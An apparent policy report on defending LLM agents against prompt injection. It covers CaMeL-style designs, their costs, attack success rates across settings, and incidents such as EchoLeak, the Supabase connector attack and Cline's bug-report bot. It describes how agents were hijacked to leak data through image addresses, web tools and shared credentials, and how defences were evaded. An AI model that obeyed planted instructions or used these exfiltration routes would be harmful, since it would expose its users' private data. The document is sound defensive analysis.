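Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply the patterns to ten applications, including a medical chatbot that passes patients' symptoms to a database or a doctor. In the safest version, the model must record the symptoms in a rigid form with no free text, so the summary cannot contain an injection. Patients whose problems do not fit the form would be worse off, but the researchers expect the chatbot to keep most of its usefulness.

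No pattern suits all ten applications, and the most widely applicable, the dual-LLM pattern, suits five. The researchers recommend combining patterns. They also list precautions that every agent should take as far as possible, such as running its actions in a sandbox. The patterns, by contrast, are more like a shared catalogue from which developers choose according to the application. However, much of the evidence for the patterns comes from reasoning about designs, and experiments can reveal drawbacks that reasoning misses.

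### How CaMeL tracks data

CaMeL, the best-tested version of the code-then-execute pattern among these designs, comes from Debenedetti and colleagues' *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It adds a way to track where each piece of data came from. Suppose that the clinic gives its inbox assistant a standing instruction to answer patients who ask when their next appointment is. The privileged model sees this instruction and a description of the available tools, but no emails. It might write a program like this:

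```
email = get_latest_email()
name = quarantined_model("Which patient is asking?", email)
time = get_next_appointment(name)
send_email(to=email.sender, body=time)
```

A special interpreter runs the program. It stores the email, the name and the time as variables, which the privileged model never sees. An instruction in the email to forward every patient record would have no effect, because the program has no step that forwards records.

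A hostile email could still make the quarantined model return another patient's name. The program would then send that patient's appointment to the attacker, using only steps that the clinic had asked for.

To address this, CaMeL's interpreter labels each value with its source and who may read it, and passes the label on to anything the program computes from that value. Before each tool call, it checks the labels against a security policy. The clinic could write a policy that lets an appointment time go only to the email address in that patient's file. The interpreter would then refuse to send the time to the attacker, even though the quarantined model had named the wrong patient.

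*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines the guarantee in two parts. First, the agent can take only actions that appear in a plan based on the user's instruction and other trusted information. Untrusted data may determine which branch of the plan the agent follows, but cannot add a new one. Second, every tool call must comply with the security policy. If the developer sets no policy, only the restriction to the plan remains, and the clinic's program could leak the appointment.

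CaMeL combines a general mechanism with local rules, much as Barth and colleagues' logic for contextual integrity takes norms as an input. Every organisation could use the same interpreter, but each would still need to label its data sources and write its own policies, and its protection would depend on how well it did so.

### What the protection costs

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on 112 tasks in which several agents cooperate to manage industrial equipment. Using CaMeL in every agent lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by an average of 13.4 points for the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The researchers had switched off the data policies, so these losses came from the fixed plans alone.

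Most of the failures arose because the agent had to commit to a plan before seeing any data. An ordinary agent that finds something unexpected can look further, whereas a CaMeL agent can do only what its program provides for. Sometimes an agent asked for data about one period, received data about another and carried on because the program didn't check the period. Better models write better programs, which may explain why they lost less.

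Data policies can reduce task completion much more. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran CaMeL on 16 simulated banking tasks, three times each. Without policies, GPT-5.2 completed 32 of the 48 runs and a second model, MiMo-v2.5, completed 34. With policies, each completed 18. With so few tasks, these figures are imprecise, but chance alone is unlikely to explain a fall of nearly half. A different system, TypeGuard, showed a similar drop on office-chat tasks, from 15 of 21 to 8. Its developers observed that many of the tasks involve data flows that no secure policy would allow.

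In the same banking tests, attacks succeeded in 5 of 622 completed runs without policies and in none of 588 with them. On these numbers, the clinic would give up almost half the assistant's usefulness to stop fewer than 1% of attacks. That could still be worthwhile for an inbox, where an attacker can make thousands of attempts, but it would be a bad trade-off for an assistant that only the clinic's staff can write to.

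The loss also depends heavily on the kind of work. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL for agents that operate ordinary desktop programs by looking at the screen and clicking. The planner cannot see the screen, so it must prepare for every pop-up and error in advance. Its programs had about 40 branches on average, compared with about four for agents that use well-defined tools such as an email function.

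Foerster and colleagues report that this design retained up to 57% of a leading model's performance. The figure comes from 109 tasks that an unprotected Claude agent could do, of which the protected agent completed 62 when allowed five attempts but only 31 on its first. Allowing five attempts is fine when the task is to find a menu setting, but much less so when it is to make a payment.

### Where the guarantee runs out

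The desktop experiments also show that an attacker can misdirect an agent without adding a step to its plan. A careful planner includes a branch for dismissing cookie notices, because so many websites have them. Foerster and colleagues disguised an advertisement as a cookie notice, and the agent clicked it and went to the attacker's website. They call this "branch steering". It is difficult to write a policy for desktop actions because a click at the same point on the screen might close a notice or delete a file.

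Even where policies make sense, the interpreter has to track every way one value can influence another, and Garby and colleagues found gaps in CaMeL's tracking. For example, a program could set a public variable to "rich" and change it to "not rich" only if a secret bank balance is low. If the balance is high, the change never happens, so CaMeL never labels the variable as secret. The program can then email the variable to anyone, even though its value reveals that the balance is high.

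Another gap is in the way CaMeL retries a program that fails. Whether a policy blocked the program can reveal one bit of secret information, such as whether a balance is above a certain amount. One bit may not matter much, but an attacker who can cause repeated retries may extract the whole secret. Developers can fix these faults, which are in a particular piece of software, but the faults show that "uses CaMeL" would be a weak requirement for a standard unless somebody also checked the implementation. *CaMeLoT* (September 2026), a successor, moves towards such checks by adding temporal logic, a formal way to describe the order of events, so that developers can verify properties before the agent runs.

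Connecting several agents creates a different problem. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which one agent queried a database, another sent notifications, and an orchestrator directed them both. Each used CaMeL without data policies. The user asked the system to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague, Julie, on Slack. The database contained a planted instruction to email the applicants' details to an outside address as well.

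The database agent and the orchestrator both kept to their plans. But the orchestrator put the summary, including the injection, into its message instructing the notification agent. The notification agent's planner treated the whole message as its user's instruction and added an email to the attacker. Peters-Gill and colleagues also prove that, under a mild assumption about what users can ask for, any such hierarchy of agents with at least one untrusted data source has this weakness.

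Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives agents separate channels for instructions and data, and the interpreter keeps anything that came from a tool out of the instruction channel. In a test with five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without protection, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and never with multi-CaMeL. The extra protection lowered task success on the industrial tasks by an average of 3.2 points. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, but Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that stronger attacks adapted to the target might still have worked.

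The Slack example is a problem for anyone writing a standard, because an assessor could find that each of the three agents met the requirement and approve a system that leaks. A conditional rule for agents also has to cover the connections between them, which may change whenever a customer adds an agent.

### Proof, and the exceptions people need

Garby and colleagues went further than repairing CaMeL and designed LLMbda, a small programming language for agents. Every value in the language carries a label, and they proved that untrusted or secret data cannot influence protected results except in ways the rules allow. Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, verified the theorems and also runs the agent. The guarantee covers every program in the language, including those a model writes while it works. It does not cover information leaked by whether a program finishes, and developers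 must still label their data sources correctly and put checks on the sensitive tools.

The test agent, Randori, completed 36 of the 48 banking runs with GPT-5.2, twice as many as CaMeL completed with its policies on. The comparison is slightly unfair to CaMeL because Randori enforces only some of the same policies. Randori also tests its program in a simulated bank before using the real one, so it can correct mistakes without exposing the planner to hostile text.

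Much of the rest of the difference comes from exceptions. Some tasks, such as paying a bill described in a file, require an agent to act on untrusted data. Randori's planner can "endorse" a piece of data, which lets the program use it where the policy would otherwise forbid it. The planner has to decide before it sees the data, so an injection in the data cannot cause an endorsement. When the researchers removed this option, completed runs with another model, Qwen3.7-plus, fell from 36 to 30.

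Endorsement shows a reviewer exactly where a program relaxes the rules. But in Randori, a language model decides which exceptions are reasonable, with no information beyond the user's request and the tools. An organisation could instead make these decisions itself, which would again require local knowledge, or ask the user each time, which would again cause reviewer fatigue.

Attacks on Randori succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs. In both, the user had told the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a false request. The planner had endorsed the file because the task was impossible otherwise. Without endorsement, the agent blocks the attack but can't pay a genuine bill either. As with Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's refund email, the agent cannot tell a real request from a false one, and a label recording the text's source does not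 help when both requests come from the same place.

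## Experiments on whether measured safety carries over between settings

A clinic that wants to know how well a model resists prompt injection will probably have to rely on attack success rates (the share of attempted injections that work) measured in simulated offices, code repositories and shopping sites. If those rates held in other settings, a standard could set a maximum and a laboratory could test each model once, as laboratories crash-test one example of a car. Experiments since 2025 mostly suggest that they do not hold. A model that resists attacks in one setting may be vulnerable in another, although attacks that succeed in one setting often work elsewhere.

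### The 2025 hijacking study

*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (January 2025) describes an early experiment by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST that evaluates AI models. CAISI tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was then one of the models most resistant to "hijacking", CAISI's term for indirect prompt injection against an agent.

The researchers used AgentDojo, an open-source test from ETH Zurich that simulates four settings: a general office called Workspace, a travel service, the messaging program Slack, and a bank. In each scenario, the agent gets an ordinary task, but the data it reads while doing that task contains instructions to do a malicious one. The attack succeeds if the agent completes the malicious task.

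The strongest of the existing attacks succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed attacks for this model using a random selection of Workspace tasks. When they tried these attacks on Workspace tasks they had held back, the success rate rose to 81%. The model and the simulated office were the same, so the 11% largely reflected how poorly the old attacks suited the new model.

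CAISI then tried the new attacks in the other three workplaces. They succeeded there too, although nobody had designed them for those settings. Real attackers may therefore not need to know much about their target's workplace. An attack perfected in another office is a real threat to the clinic, and a low attack success rate in that office is weak reassurance.

The result also depends on which harms the testers think to include. CAISI added several that AgentDojo lacked and often got the agent to carry them out. These included running a program from an untrusted website and sending all of a user's cloud files to a stranger.

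An average success rate can also hide large differences between tasks. CAISI tested five malicious tasks, ranging from sending a stranger a harmless email to stealing the user's five largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57%, but downloading and running a malicious script often succeeded, while the large file theft rarely did. Two organisations could reasonably interpret these results in opposite ways, because a company whose agent cannot run programs can ignore the script, while a law firm might refuse to accept even a small chance of the theft.

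When CAISI made 25 attempts at each attack, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. This is well below the rate that independent attempts would give, probably because some tasks remained much harder to achieve than others.

### Attackers who adapt to a defence

The jump from 11% to 81% does not seem peculiar to the one model tested, which is now two years old. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its own rules). Most of the original developers had reported attack success rates near zero. When Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues cite this work in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) to explain why fixed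 sets of attacks soon go out of date.

The developers' defences probably did stop the attacks they tried, so their original figures were not necessarily wrong. But real attackers can adapt to a defence, and testing against a fixed list of attacks does not account for this. A standard that required filters to block 99% of injections would mean little unless it also specified who attacks, how many attempts they get and whether they know which filter they face. Designs such as CaMeL are less vulnerable to this problem because their limits on the agent's plan do not depend on recognising an attack.

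A more recent comparison shows how much the attacker matters when everything else stays the same. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026), a report on the model's abilities and risks, includes two tests on the same 40 coding scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. Both used Shade, an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan that learns to find weaknesses in models. An older version of Shade succeeded in 0.3% of its attempts against Claude Sonnet 5. A newer version, which Gray Swan had trained for longer and on more varied attacks, succeeded in 19.47%. Against Claude Opus 5, the rate rose from 2.68% to 90.93%.

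Anthropic regards the newer test as a stress test rather than a forecast, because Shade had practised on the scenarios used in it. Real attackers usually don't know the details of their target, and each extra attempt makes them more likely to be noticed. This argument is fair for software that a company builds for itself, but less convincing for a popular email assistant, because an attacker can subscribe to the same product and practise on their own inbox.

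### One model in several settings

Developers now often publish separate rates for different kinds of work. In coding tests, the agent edits software and runs commands; in computer-use tests, it operates desktop programs through the screen; and in tool-use tests, it calls functions such as "search orders". The table gives Anthropic's results for Sonnet 5 with extended thinking, in which the model reasons at length before acting. The last column gives results with prompt injection probes, which check tool results for hidden instructions before the model acts on them. For browsing, the tests in that column also used a program that blocks dangerous-looking actions.

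| Setting | Attacker | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios with any success | Attempts that succeeded with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Older Shade, 200 attempts per scenario | 0.3% | 7 of 40 | 0.09% |
| Coding | Newer Shade, 200 attempts per scenario | 19.47% | 36 of 40 | 15.76% |
| Computer use | Shade, 200 attempts per scenario | 2.25% | 4 of 14 | 1.46% |
| Browsing | Attacks developed against Claude Opus 4.7, 10 attempts per scenario | 0.28% | 2 of 110 | 0% |

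The two coding rows differ from each other more than the computer-use and browsing rows do. However, the table does not measure how dangerous each setting is, because the scenarios, attackers and number of attempts all change from row to row. The browsing figures come from attacks that testers developed against an older model and did not adapt to Sonnet 5, so the 0% is more comparable to CAISI's 11% than to its 81%.

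Even the ranking of models changes with the setting. Sonnet 5 did better than Opus 5 in both coding tests and in browsing, where attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 2.09% of the time. Opus 5 did much better in computer use, where attacks succeeded 0.18% of the time against it and 2.25% of the time against Sonnet 5. A company that chose Sonnet 5 for its coding results and then used it to operate desktop programs might well have picked the wrong model.

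Results for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, varied even more between settings. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reports that none of 200 attempts succeeded in a restricted coding environment, even without extra safeguards. In computer use with extended thinking, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the rate had reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

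In a public challenge that Willison describes, people tried to make an email assistant running the same model leak a secret, and nobody succeeded in 6,000 attempts. If the attempts had been independent and equally good, the true success rate would probably be below about one in 2,000. They were surely neither, since many people who enter a public challenge try a few obvious ideas and leave.

The assistant's task was also easier than a clinic's would be. It was instructed never to reveal credentials, run commands or send data out because of anything in an email. A flat ban works when no legitimate sender needs the secret information, but the clinic's inbox assistant has to discuss appointments with some of the people who write to it, so it must decide who they are. Willison sees the result as a sign that training has made injection much harder, but he still would not recommend a production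 system in which an injection could do irreversible damage.

Tests can also omit a route by which hostile text reaches the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published later in September, reports that the model matched or outperformed Opus 5 on every prompt injection test in the document, but is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. Anthropic's developer guide, *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5*, suggests marking text that a user has pasted if the model follows instructions inside it.

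The clinic therefore could not use a good score on hostile web pages and tool results to predict how its records assistant would treat a letter that a nurse pastes in.

### The same safeguard with different effects

Even if attack rates do not carry over between settings, the benefit of a safeguard might. A standard could then require the safeguard everywhere without predicting the final rate. Anthropic's tests of probes only partly support this. Against the newer Shade, the probes cut the attack success rate on Opus 5 from 90.93% to 18.21%, a reduction of four fifths, but on Sonnet 5 they cut it from 19.47% to 15.76%, a reduction of one fifth. In computer use, they made no difference to Opus 5's already low rate.

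How effective the probes appear also depends on how success is measured. They stopped most individual attacks on Opus 5 in coding, but the newer Shade still succeeded at least once in all 40 scenarios. The probes would be very useful to an organisation that expects one careless attempt a year, but they would mainly delay a persistent attacker, which is of little use unless somebody is watching for attacks.

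Safeguards can also interfere with each other. To stop people from misusing Fable 5.1's skills, a filter passes requests that might involve hacking to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the coding test with the older Shade, Opus 4.8 handled 95% of the requests that received a valid response, and 9.77% of the attacks on it succeeded. Fable 5.1 handled 369 requests, and no attack on it succeeded. With the newer Shade, Fable answered 2,826 requests, and every successful attack again came through Opus 4.8.

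So a precaution against misuse seems to have made the product easier to hijack. The filter may have sent the most dangerous attacks to the older model and the weaker ones to Fable, which would make the older model look more vulnerable by comparison than it is. But customers use the whole system, not just the model, so the overall rate is what matters to them. Anthropic is working on how its filters interact.

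The company could easily have missed this problem. Gray Swan also tested Fable 5.1 on its fixed collection of attacks from public competitions, where the substitution made no visible difference. Attacks succeeded in one of 1,653 runs that the older model handled and in four of 5,471 that Fable handled.

The two tests even gave different results for which setting is more dangerous for Fable 5.1, with computer use riskier on the fixed collection from the competition and coding riskier under Shade. On the fixed collection, an attacker with 15 attempts had a 4.1% chance of success in computer use, 0.3% in coding and 0.0% in tool use. Shade succeeded in 0.07% of its computer-use attempts, but in 9.26% of its coding attempts in the older version and 56.87% in the newer one.

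Comparisons between companies need similar care. Over the whole fixed collection of attacks, an attacker with 15 attempts had a 1.0% chance of success against Fable 5.1, 9.2% against Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, and between 24% and 53% against most other leading models. Gray Swan ran these tests, which makes them more credible than a company's tests of its own product. However, Anthropic reports results only for models that the competitors had not attacked, because attacks tailored to one model make it look worse than the others. The scores therefore measure resistance to attacks developed against different models, and are much less informative about an attacker who studies Fable than about one who reuses old attacks.

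### Attacks that carry over between models

The competition behind this collection gives the best evidence on how far attacks spread. Dziemian and colleagues describe its first round, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models from 2025 and succeeded 8,648 times. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

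On average, attackers succeeded 4.82% of the time in tool use, 3.13% in computer use and 2.51% in coding. These averages would mislead someone who had already chosen Opus 4.5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were both weakest in computer use, with attack success rates of 1.1% and 16.2%. Coding may also have looked safer than it is, because its scenarios were based on transcripts from real coding tools and may have resembled material from the models' safety training.

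The researchers then tried 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. The 44 attacks in this set that had succeeded against Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, worked 44–81% of the time on the others, depending on the model. None of the attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, a much weaker model, worked on Opus 4.5. One group of 63 nearly identical attacks succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. Models from different companies evidently share some weaknesses. Dziemian and colleagues suspect these come from how developers train models to follow instructions.

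This is useful for standardising testing, because a shared set of attacks that have beaten the most resistant models could reveal weaknesses in many products. A failure would be informative even if the product worked in a quite different setting. A pass would be much less informative, because it would show only that the product had survived known attacks, which its developers might have trained it on.

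The reverse inference, from a model's general ability to its security, looks even weaker. Dziemian and colleagues compared attack success with scores on a difficult science exam and found a correlation of −0.31, too weak to distinguish from chance with so few models. More capable Claude models were more resistant to attack. But Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar exam scores, while their attack success rates were 8.5% and 4.8%. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* concludes that comparative tests can help users understand the risks of models they are considering. That seems right if the tests include the kind of work the user has in mind.

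The competition's rates could overstate or understate the risk in a real deployment. Attackers could see the whole conversation before writing their text and knew exactly which action they had to cause, while a stranger emailing a clinic would rarely have either advantage. But they had only one turn to do it. In most scenarios, the attack also had to stay hidden, so the attacker scored nothing if the agent did the harm and then told the user. A clinic whose records had gone to a stranger would hardly consider that a successful defence, though it would at least know about the breach and could respond.

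Successes against each model rose roughly in proportion to attempts, and the attackers had not run out of ideas when the contest's three weeks were up. The prizes totalled $40,000, so participants had a reason to stop once the remaining rewards no longer justified the effort. Someone who wants a particular company's payroll may think it worth continuing for months.

### Tests of appropriate sharing

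A tool that resists attackers may still disclose information to the wrong person. The receptionist who learned about a psychiatrist's notes had not attacked anything. Researchers test whether tools share information only with the right people by using invented situations, often based on contextual integrity. Zhao and Lin's office tasks are a recent test of a similar kind.

*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, November 2025) tests assistants that remember facts about their users. The researchers invented people with more than 100 personal details each, and set tasks for which some details were necessary and others inappropriate to share. Which details were appropriate varied by task, so a model could not pass by always keeping certain topics secret.

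GPT-5's rate of inappropriate disclosure was 0.1% with a single task and 9.6% over 40 tasks. It reached 25.1% when the model ran the same prompts five times. The model leaked different details in response to identical prompts. A test that asks each question once can therefore greatly underestimate how much an assistant will disclose over a month of ordinary use, even if nobody attacks it.

*PrivacyLens* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2024), an older test, found that models were better at answering questions about whether a disclosure would be acceptable than at avoiding unacceptable disclosures in messages they wrote themselves. Even when instructed to protect privacy, GPT-4 leaked sensitive information in 25.68% of cases and Llama-3-70B in 38.69%. Both models are out of date, so these rates should not be used to judge current products. The gap between answering and acting is the more durable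 finding, and it gives assessors a reason to observe what an agent does as well as question it about privacy.

In these tests, the researchers have to decide which answer counts as correct, even where that depends on the workplace. For example, workplaces differ on whether an assistant should mention a colleague's illness when rearranging a meeting. Attack tests mostly avoid this problem, because nearly everyone agrees that an agent should not email a stranger the company's files. A hospital could reuse the researchers' method, but if it also reused their answers, it would be testing whether its assistant followed someone else's norms.

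### From attack rates to damage

Tests measure only how often attacks succeed. To estimate its risk, the clinic would also have to know how many people will attack it and how much harm a successful attack would do.

Most scoring counts every successful attack equally, regardless of the harm it does. In one of the competition's scenarios, the agent marks an email about an important contract deadline as read, so the user misses it. In another kind of attack, a coding agent inserts a backdoor into a company's software. Anthropic checked the successful browsing attacks by hand and found that all of them were in low-severity scenarios. This is useful to know, but the scenarios' designers had decided in advance how much harm an attack could do.

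Dziemian and colleagues also simulated the data, filling their tool-use scenarios with prepared replies or text from another language model. This was a sensible choice, since testing on real medical files would be hard to justify. But simulated records contain only the secrets somebody thought to include. A real shared drive can contain forgotten offer letters and folders whose permissions nobody has checked for years, so an attack that would be a minor success in the simulation could do far more damage there.

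Testers are moving closer to real products. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, lists repeat rounds of the Gray Swan competition up to August 2026 and describes a new three-week contest with large prizes for attacks on production agent harnesses, the software around the model. The contest can expose faults in that software that earlier rounds would have missed, but it cannot include the files, permissions and working habits of each organisation that will install the product.

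## What security failures in deployed products show

Researchers have been breaking into products in daily use for years. By June 2025, Willison had collected dozens of examples of private data leaking from such products, including ChatGPT in April 2023, Slack in August 2024 and ChatGPT's Operator agent in February 2025.

Security failures in deployed products are another way to test whether good practice carries over between organisations. If the same few precautions would have prevented leaks from unrelated products, developers can share those precautions, but shared advice would not have helped much if each leak was caused by something peculiar to one organisation.

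Five cases from 2025 and 2026 cover four kinds of product. Two concern Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using a company's emails, chats and files. *EchoLeak* (2025) is a case study of the first flaw, and Simonovich announced three more in *ReLeak* (2026) on 3 December. In *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025), the database company Supabase responds to an attack on its connector for AI agents. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) explains how a bot that sorted bug reports exposed the company's publishing credentials. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* describes a leak from Rovo, the agent in Atlassian's project-management and document software.

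| Case | What the tool could reach | Who could place text before it | How data or control got out | Known harm | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot (2025) | Work emails, chats and files | Anyone who could email the user | An image that loaded automatically through an approved Microsoft address | None; researchers demonstrated it | Microsoft patched its service |
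| Supabase connector (2025) | A developer's database, including private records | A customer who could fill in a text field | The agent copied private data into a field the customer could read | None reported; researchers demonstrated it | Supabase advised against connecting agents to live data and planned finer permissions |
| Cline bug-report bot (2026) | A command line and, indirectly, publishing credentials | Anyone with a GitHub account | Someone used an exposed credential to publish an altered version of Cline | About 4,000 downloads of a version that installed an unwanted program | Cline removed the bot and its long-lived publishing credentials |
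| Atlassian Rovo (2026) | Tickets, documents and connected services | The author of any file, ticket or web page that Rovo read | A tool that opened web addresses | None reported; researchers demonstrated it | Nothing more than two months after the report, according to PromptArmor |
| ReLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot (2026) | Work emails, chats and files | Anyone who could email the user | An image address, a link to a saved file, or code | None known; researchers demonstrated it | Microsoft patched all three routes |

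### Exits that looked closed

EchoLeak began with an email containing hidden instructions. The recipient did not have to open it. When the recipient later asked Copilot an ordinary question, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal material and followed the instructions, putting private data into the address of an image that then loaded automatically.

*EchoLeak* describes an attack on Microsoft's Copilot that got past three obvious precautions Microsoft had taken: a classifier to detect prompt injections, a filter to remove links from Copilot's answers, and a browser rule that allowed content only from approved addresses. The browser rule failed because one approved address belonged to a Microsoft service that could fetch content from elsewhere, and the attack used that service to send the data out.

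Restricting where images can load from is a common precaution, and Microsoft could truthfully have told an auditor that it did this. To find the flaw, the auditor would have had to ask whether any approved address could forward a request to an unapproved one. Microsoft could investigate that, but its customers could not easily do so.

Rovo's web search setting had a similar problem. An administrator could turn off web search for the whole organisation, but PromptArmor found that Rovo kept the tool for opening search results. A hidden instruction could make Rovo add the text of tickets to an attacker's web address and open it, and the attacker could then read the text in the website's log. A suitable precaution would be to stop the tool from opening any address that Rovo has composed itself. This would work whatever the tickets were about, but it would also break some legitimate uses, such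 as searching a site by putting the search terms in the address.

Another control failed in the ReLeak attacks. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) reports that Microsoft's documentation described a block on outgoing traffic from the sandbox, but that the block failed.

A customer who read the settings and documentation carefully could therefore have believed that data had no way to leak out. A more reliable check would be to plant a harmless marked record and try to extract it by every available route. Any organisation could do this without first deciding which of its data is sensitive. But the test covers only the routes the tester thinks of, and Microsoft, which has far more security staff than most of its customers, still had three open routes a year after EchoLeak.

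In between, other researchers found more routes. The Next Web describes SearchLeak, a flaw from June 2026 that could have exposed emails, calendar entries and files if a user clicked one link to a genuine microsoft.com address. In August, TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot* reported CoSnitch, a chain of flaws that attackers could exploit with malicious links and text planted in Copilot's memory. Cato AI Labs, which found ReLeak, concluded that "too little progress has been made" (Faisal, 2026, *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*).

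The usual remedy is to block data leaks one route at a time. The Copilot cases suggest that this does not last, because the assistant still reads strangers' emails alongside private files. The alternative is to keep the emails and files separate, but many people buy Copilot so that it can answer questions using both.

### Who was able to fix the problem

Microsoft runs Copilot on its own servers, so it could close each route for every customer at once. A hospital and a law firm got the same protection, and neither had to tell Microsoft anything about its files. This kind of central patch comes closest to a fixed control of all the remedies in these cases, but it still took months. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that the discoverers of EchoLeak contacted Microsoft in January 2025 and that Microsoft completed the patch in May.

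Supabase was in a weaker position because its connector was, at the time, open-source software that developers or other companies ran themselves. Supabase could change the code and the advice but not the installations. A company called General Analysis demonstrated the attack by putting instructions in a text field that customers could fill in. When a developer used an agent to read the field, the agent fetched private records and wrote them where the attacker could see them.

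Supabase databases have row-level security, which limits the records each user can see. Supabase says that the connector does not bypass this feature, but acknowledges that the connector had higher privileges in this case. The attacker used those privileges, much as the clinic's receptionist used the records assistant's.

Willison (2025) noted in July that the connector's documentation already recommended read-only mode, which would have stopped the demonstrated attack by preventing the agent from writing to the database. To follow this advice, a developer only has to know whether the agent needs to write.

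Read-only mode might not be enough if the agent also had an email tool or could open web pages. Unlike Supabase, the developer can know which other tools are installed. Supabase warns that prompt injection remains the main concern even in read-only mode.

It first tried general remedies. It wrapped query results in warnings telling the model not to follow instructions inside them, tested the warnings on weaker models and experimented with classifiers. It concludes, in a section headed "Where We Got It Wrong", that these measures reduced the risk but did not eliminate it. It now advises developers never to connect an agent directly to production data, meaning the live records of real users, and to use a test database or anonymised records instead.

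This advice is simple, and nearly every developer knows which database is live. But Supabase also says that many of its users, who build software alone by describing what they want to an AI, have no separate test database. They would have to change how they work to follow the advice. The advice also rules out products like the clinic's inbox assistant, which is useless without real appointments. Elsewhere in its post, Supabase allows for such cases by making an exception for platforms with "extremely strict controls" and recommending CaMeL to developers who run the whole system.

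### A connection that Cline missed

In December 2025, Cline, which makes a coding agent, added a bot to read and sort the bug reports on its GitHub page. The bot ran on Claude, and anyone with a GitHub account could send it text. It could run commands, but only on a temporary machine, and its account could read Cline's code but not change it.

These limits look like a reasonable attempt to apply least privilege. But the temporary machine shared saved files with the process that built Cline's nightly releases, and that process had access to the publishing credentials. An attacker who took control of the bot could therefore take over the release process by tampering with the shared files.

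Meta had already published its Rule of Two. The bot clearly read untrusted text and could change things, but whether it could access a sensitive system depended on the shared store. A developer who did not know about the store could have applied the rule in good faith and concluded that the bot complied.

Part of the missing knowledge applied to all GitHub users. GitHub makes the shared store available to every automated process in a project, including those that never use it, and someone could have written a general warning about this. But only Cline was well placed to notice that it had put a bot open to strangers in the same project as its release credentials.

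If Cline had used a cruder rule that banned command lines for any agent that reads strangers' text, it would have prevented the attack without anyone having to trace the connection. Cline now says that giving such a bot a command line is equivalent to giving one to every GitHub user, which is close to David C's advice to assume that anyone who can get text to a model can use its tools. But the ban would also block a well-isolated bot that runs code to reproduce a reported bug. In general, rules that require less knowledge from developers will forbid more products that are harmless.

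The later mistakes had little to do with LLMs. Adnan Khan, a security researcher, reported the flaw on 1 January 2026, but Cline did nothing until he published it on 9 February. Cline then removed the bot within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials, but deleted the wrong token. Its management page showed no active tokens, so Cline believed the replacement was complete. Eight days later, someone used the surviving token to publish an altered version of Cline.

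Ordinary security practice would have prevented this even after the bot had exposed the token. Cline needed to have someone read security reports and to test that the old credential no longer worked. Any software company could adopt both measures without knowing anything about prompt injection.

The altered version was available for about eight hours. Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* reports that the security company StepSecurity estimated roughly 4,000 downloads. The only change was an instruction to install OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source program, and Cline says that nobody accessed any user data. The harm was small because of what the intruder chose to publish. The intruder could have used the same token to send malicious code to thousands of programmers' computers.

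### Describing the failures in common terms

Two public systems helped people describe EchoLeak consistently. The CVE catalogue, which lists individual flaws where CWE lists types of flaw, gave it a number, and a standard formula is used to score its severity. Scores from the formula can still differ. Microsoft scored EchoLeak at 9.3 out of 10 (critical), while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5 (high), according to the vulnerability database GCVE (2025).

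The formula combines the answers to eight questions, and the two assessors agreed on six. Both said, for example, that an attacker could exploit the flaw over a network without an account. They disagreed on whether the harm could spread beyond the flawed component and whether the attacker could alter information as well as read it. The first disagreement may depend on whether the emails and files that Copilot reads count as part of Copilot. Using common terms showed exactly where the assessors disagreed but could not resolve the disagreement.

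The record also lists EchoLeak under CWE-74, a general entry for injection, rather than the "confused deputy" entry that David C prefers for LLMs. Either choice is defensible, but anyone searching the catalogue for confused deputies to learn from past failures would miss one of the best-known LLM cases.

Even the lethal trifecta can change meaning as people repeat it. Supabase's post lists Willison's three capabilities correctly, then restates them "in technical terms" as a model that interprets instructions, the ability to call tools, and access to sensitive data. The second list omits exposure to untrusted content, even though the attack the post discusses started with hostile text in a customer's field. A developer who relied on that list would flag almost every agent with private data and would not think to check who wrote the text the agent reads.

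### How common the risky combination is

*AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security* (Neelou, Malenkovich and Polyakov, 2026) assessed 100 agents and found the lethal trifecta in 98. The two exceptions were a general assistant and a data engineering agent.

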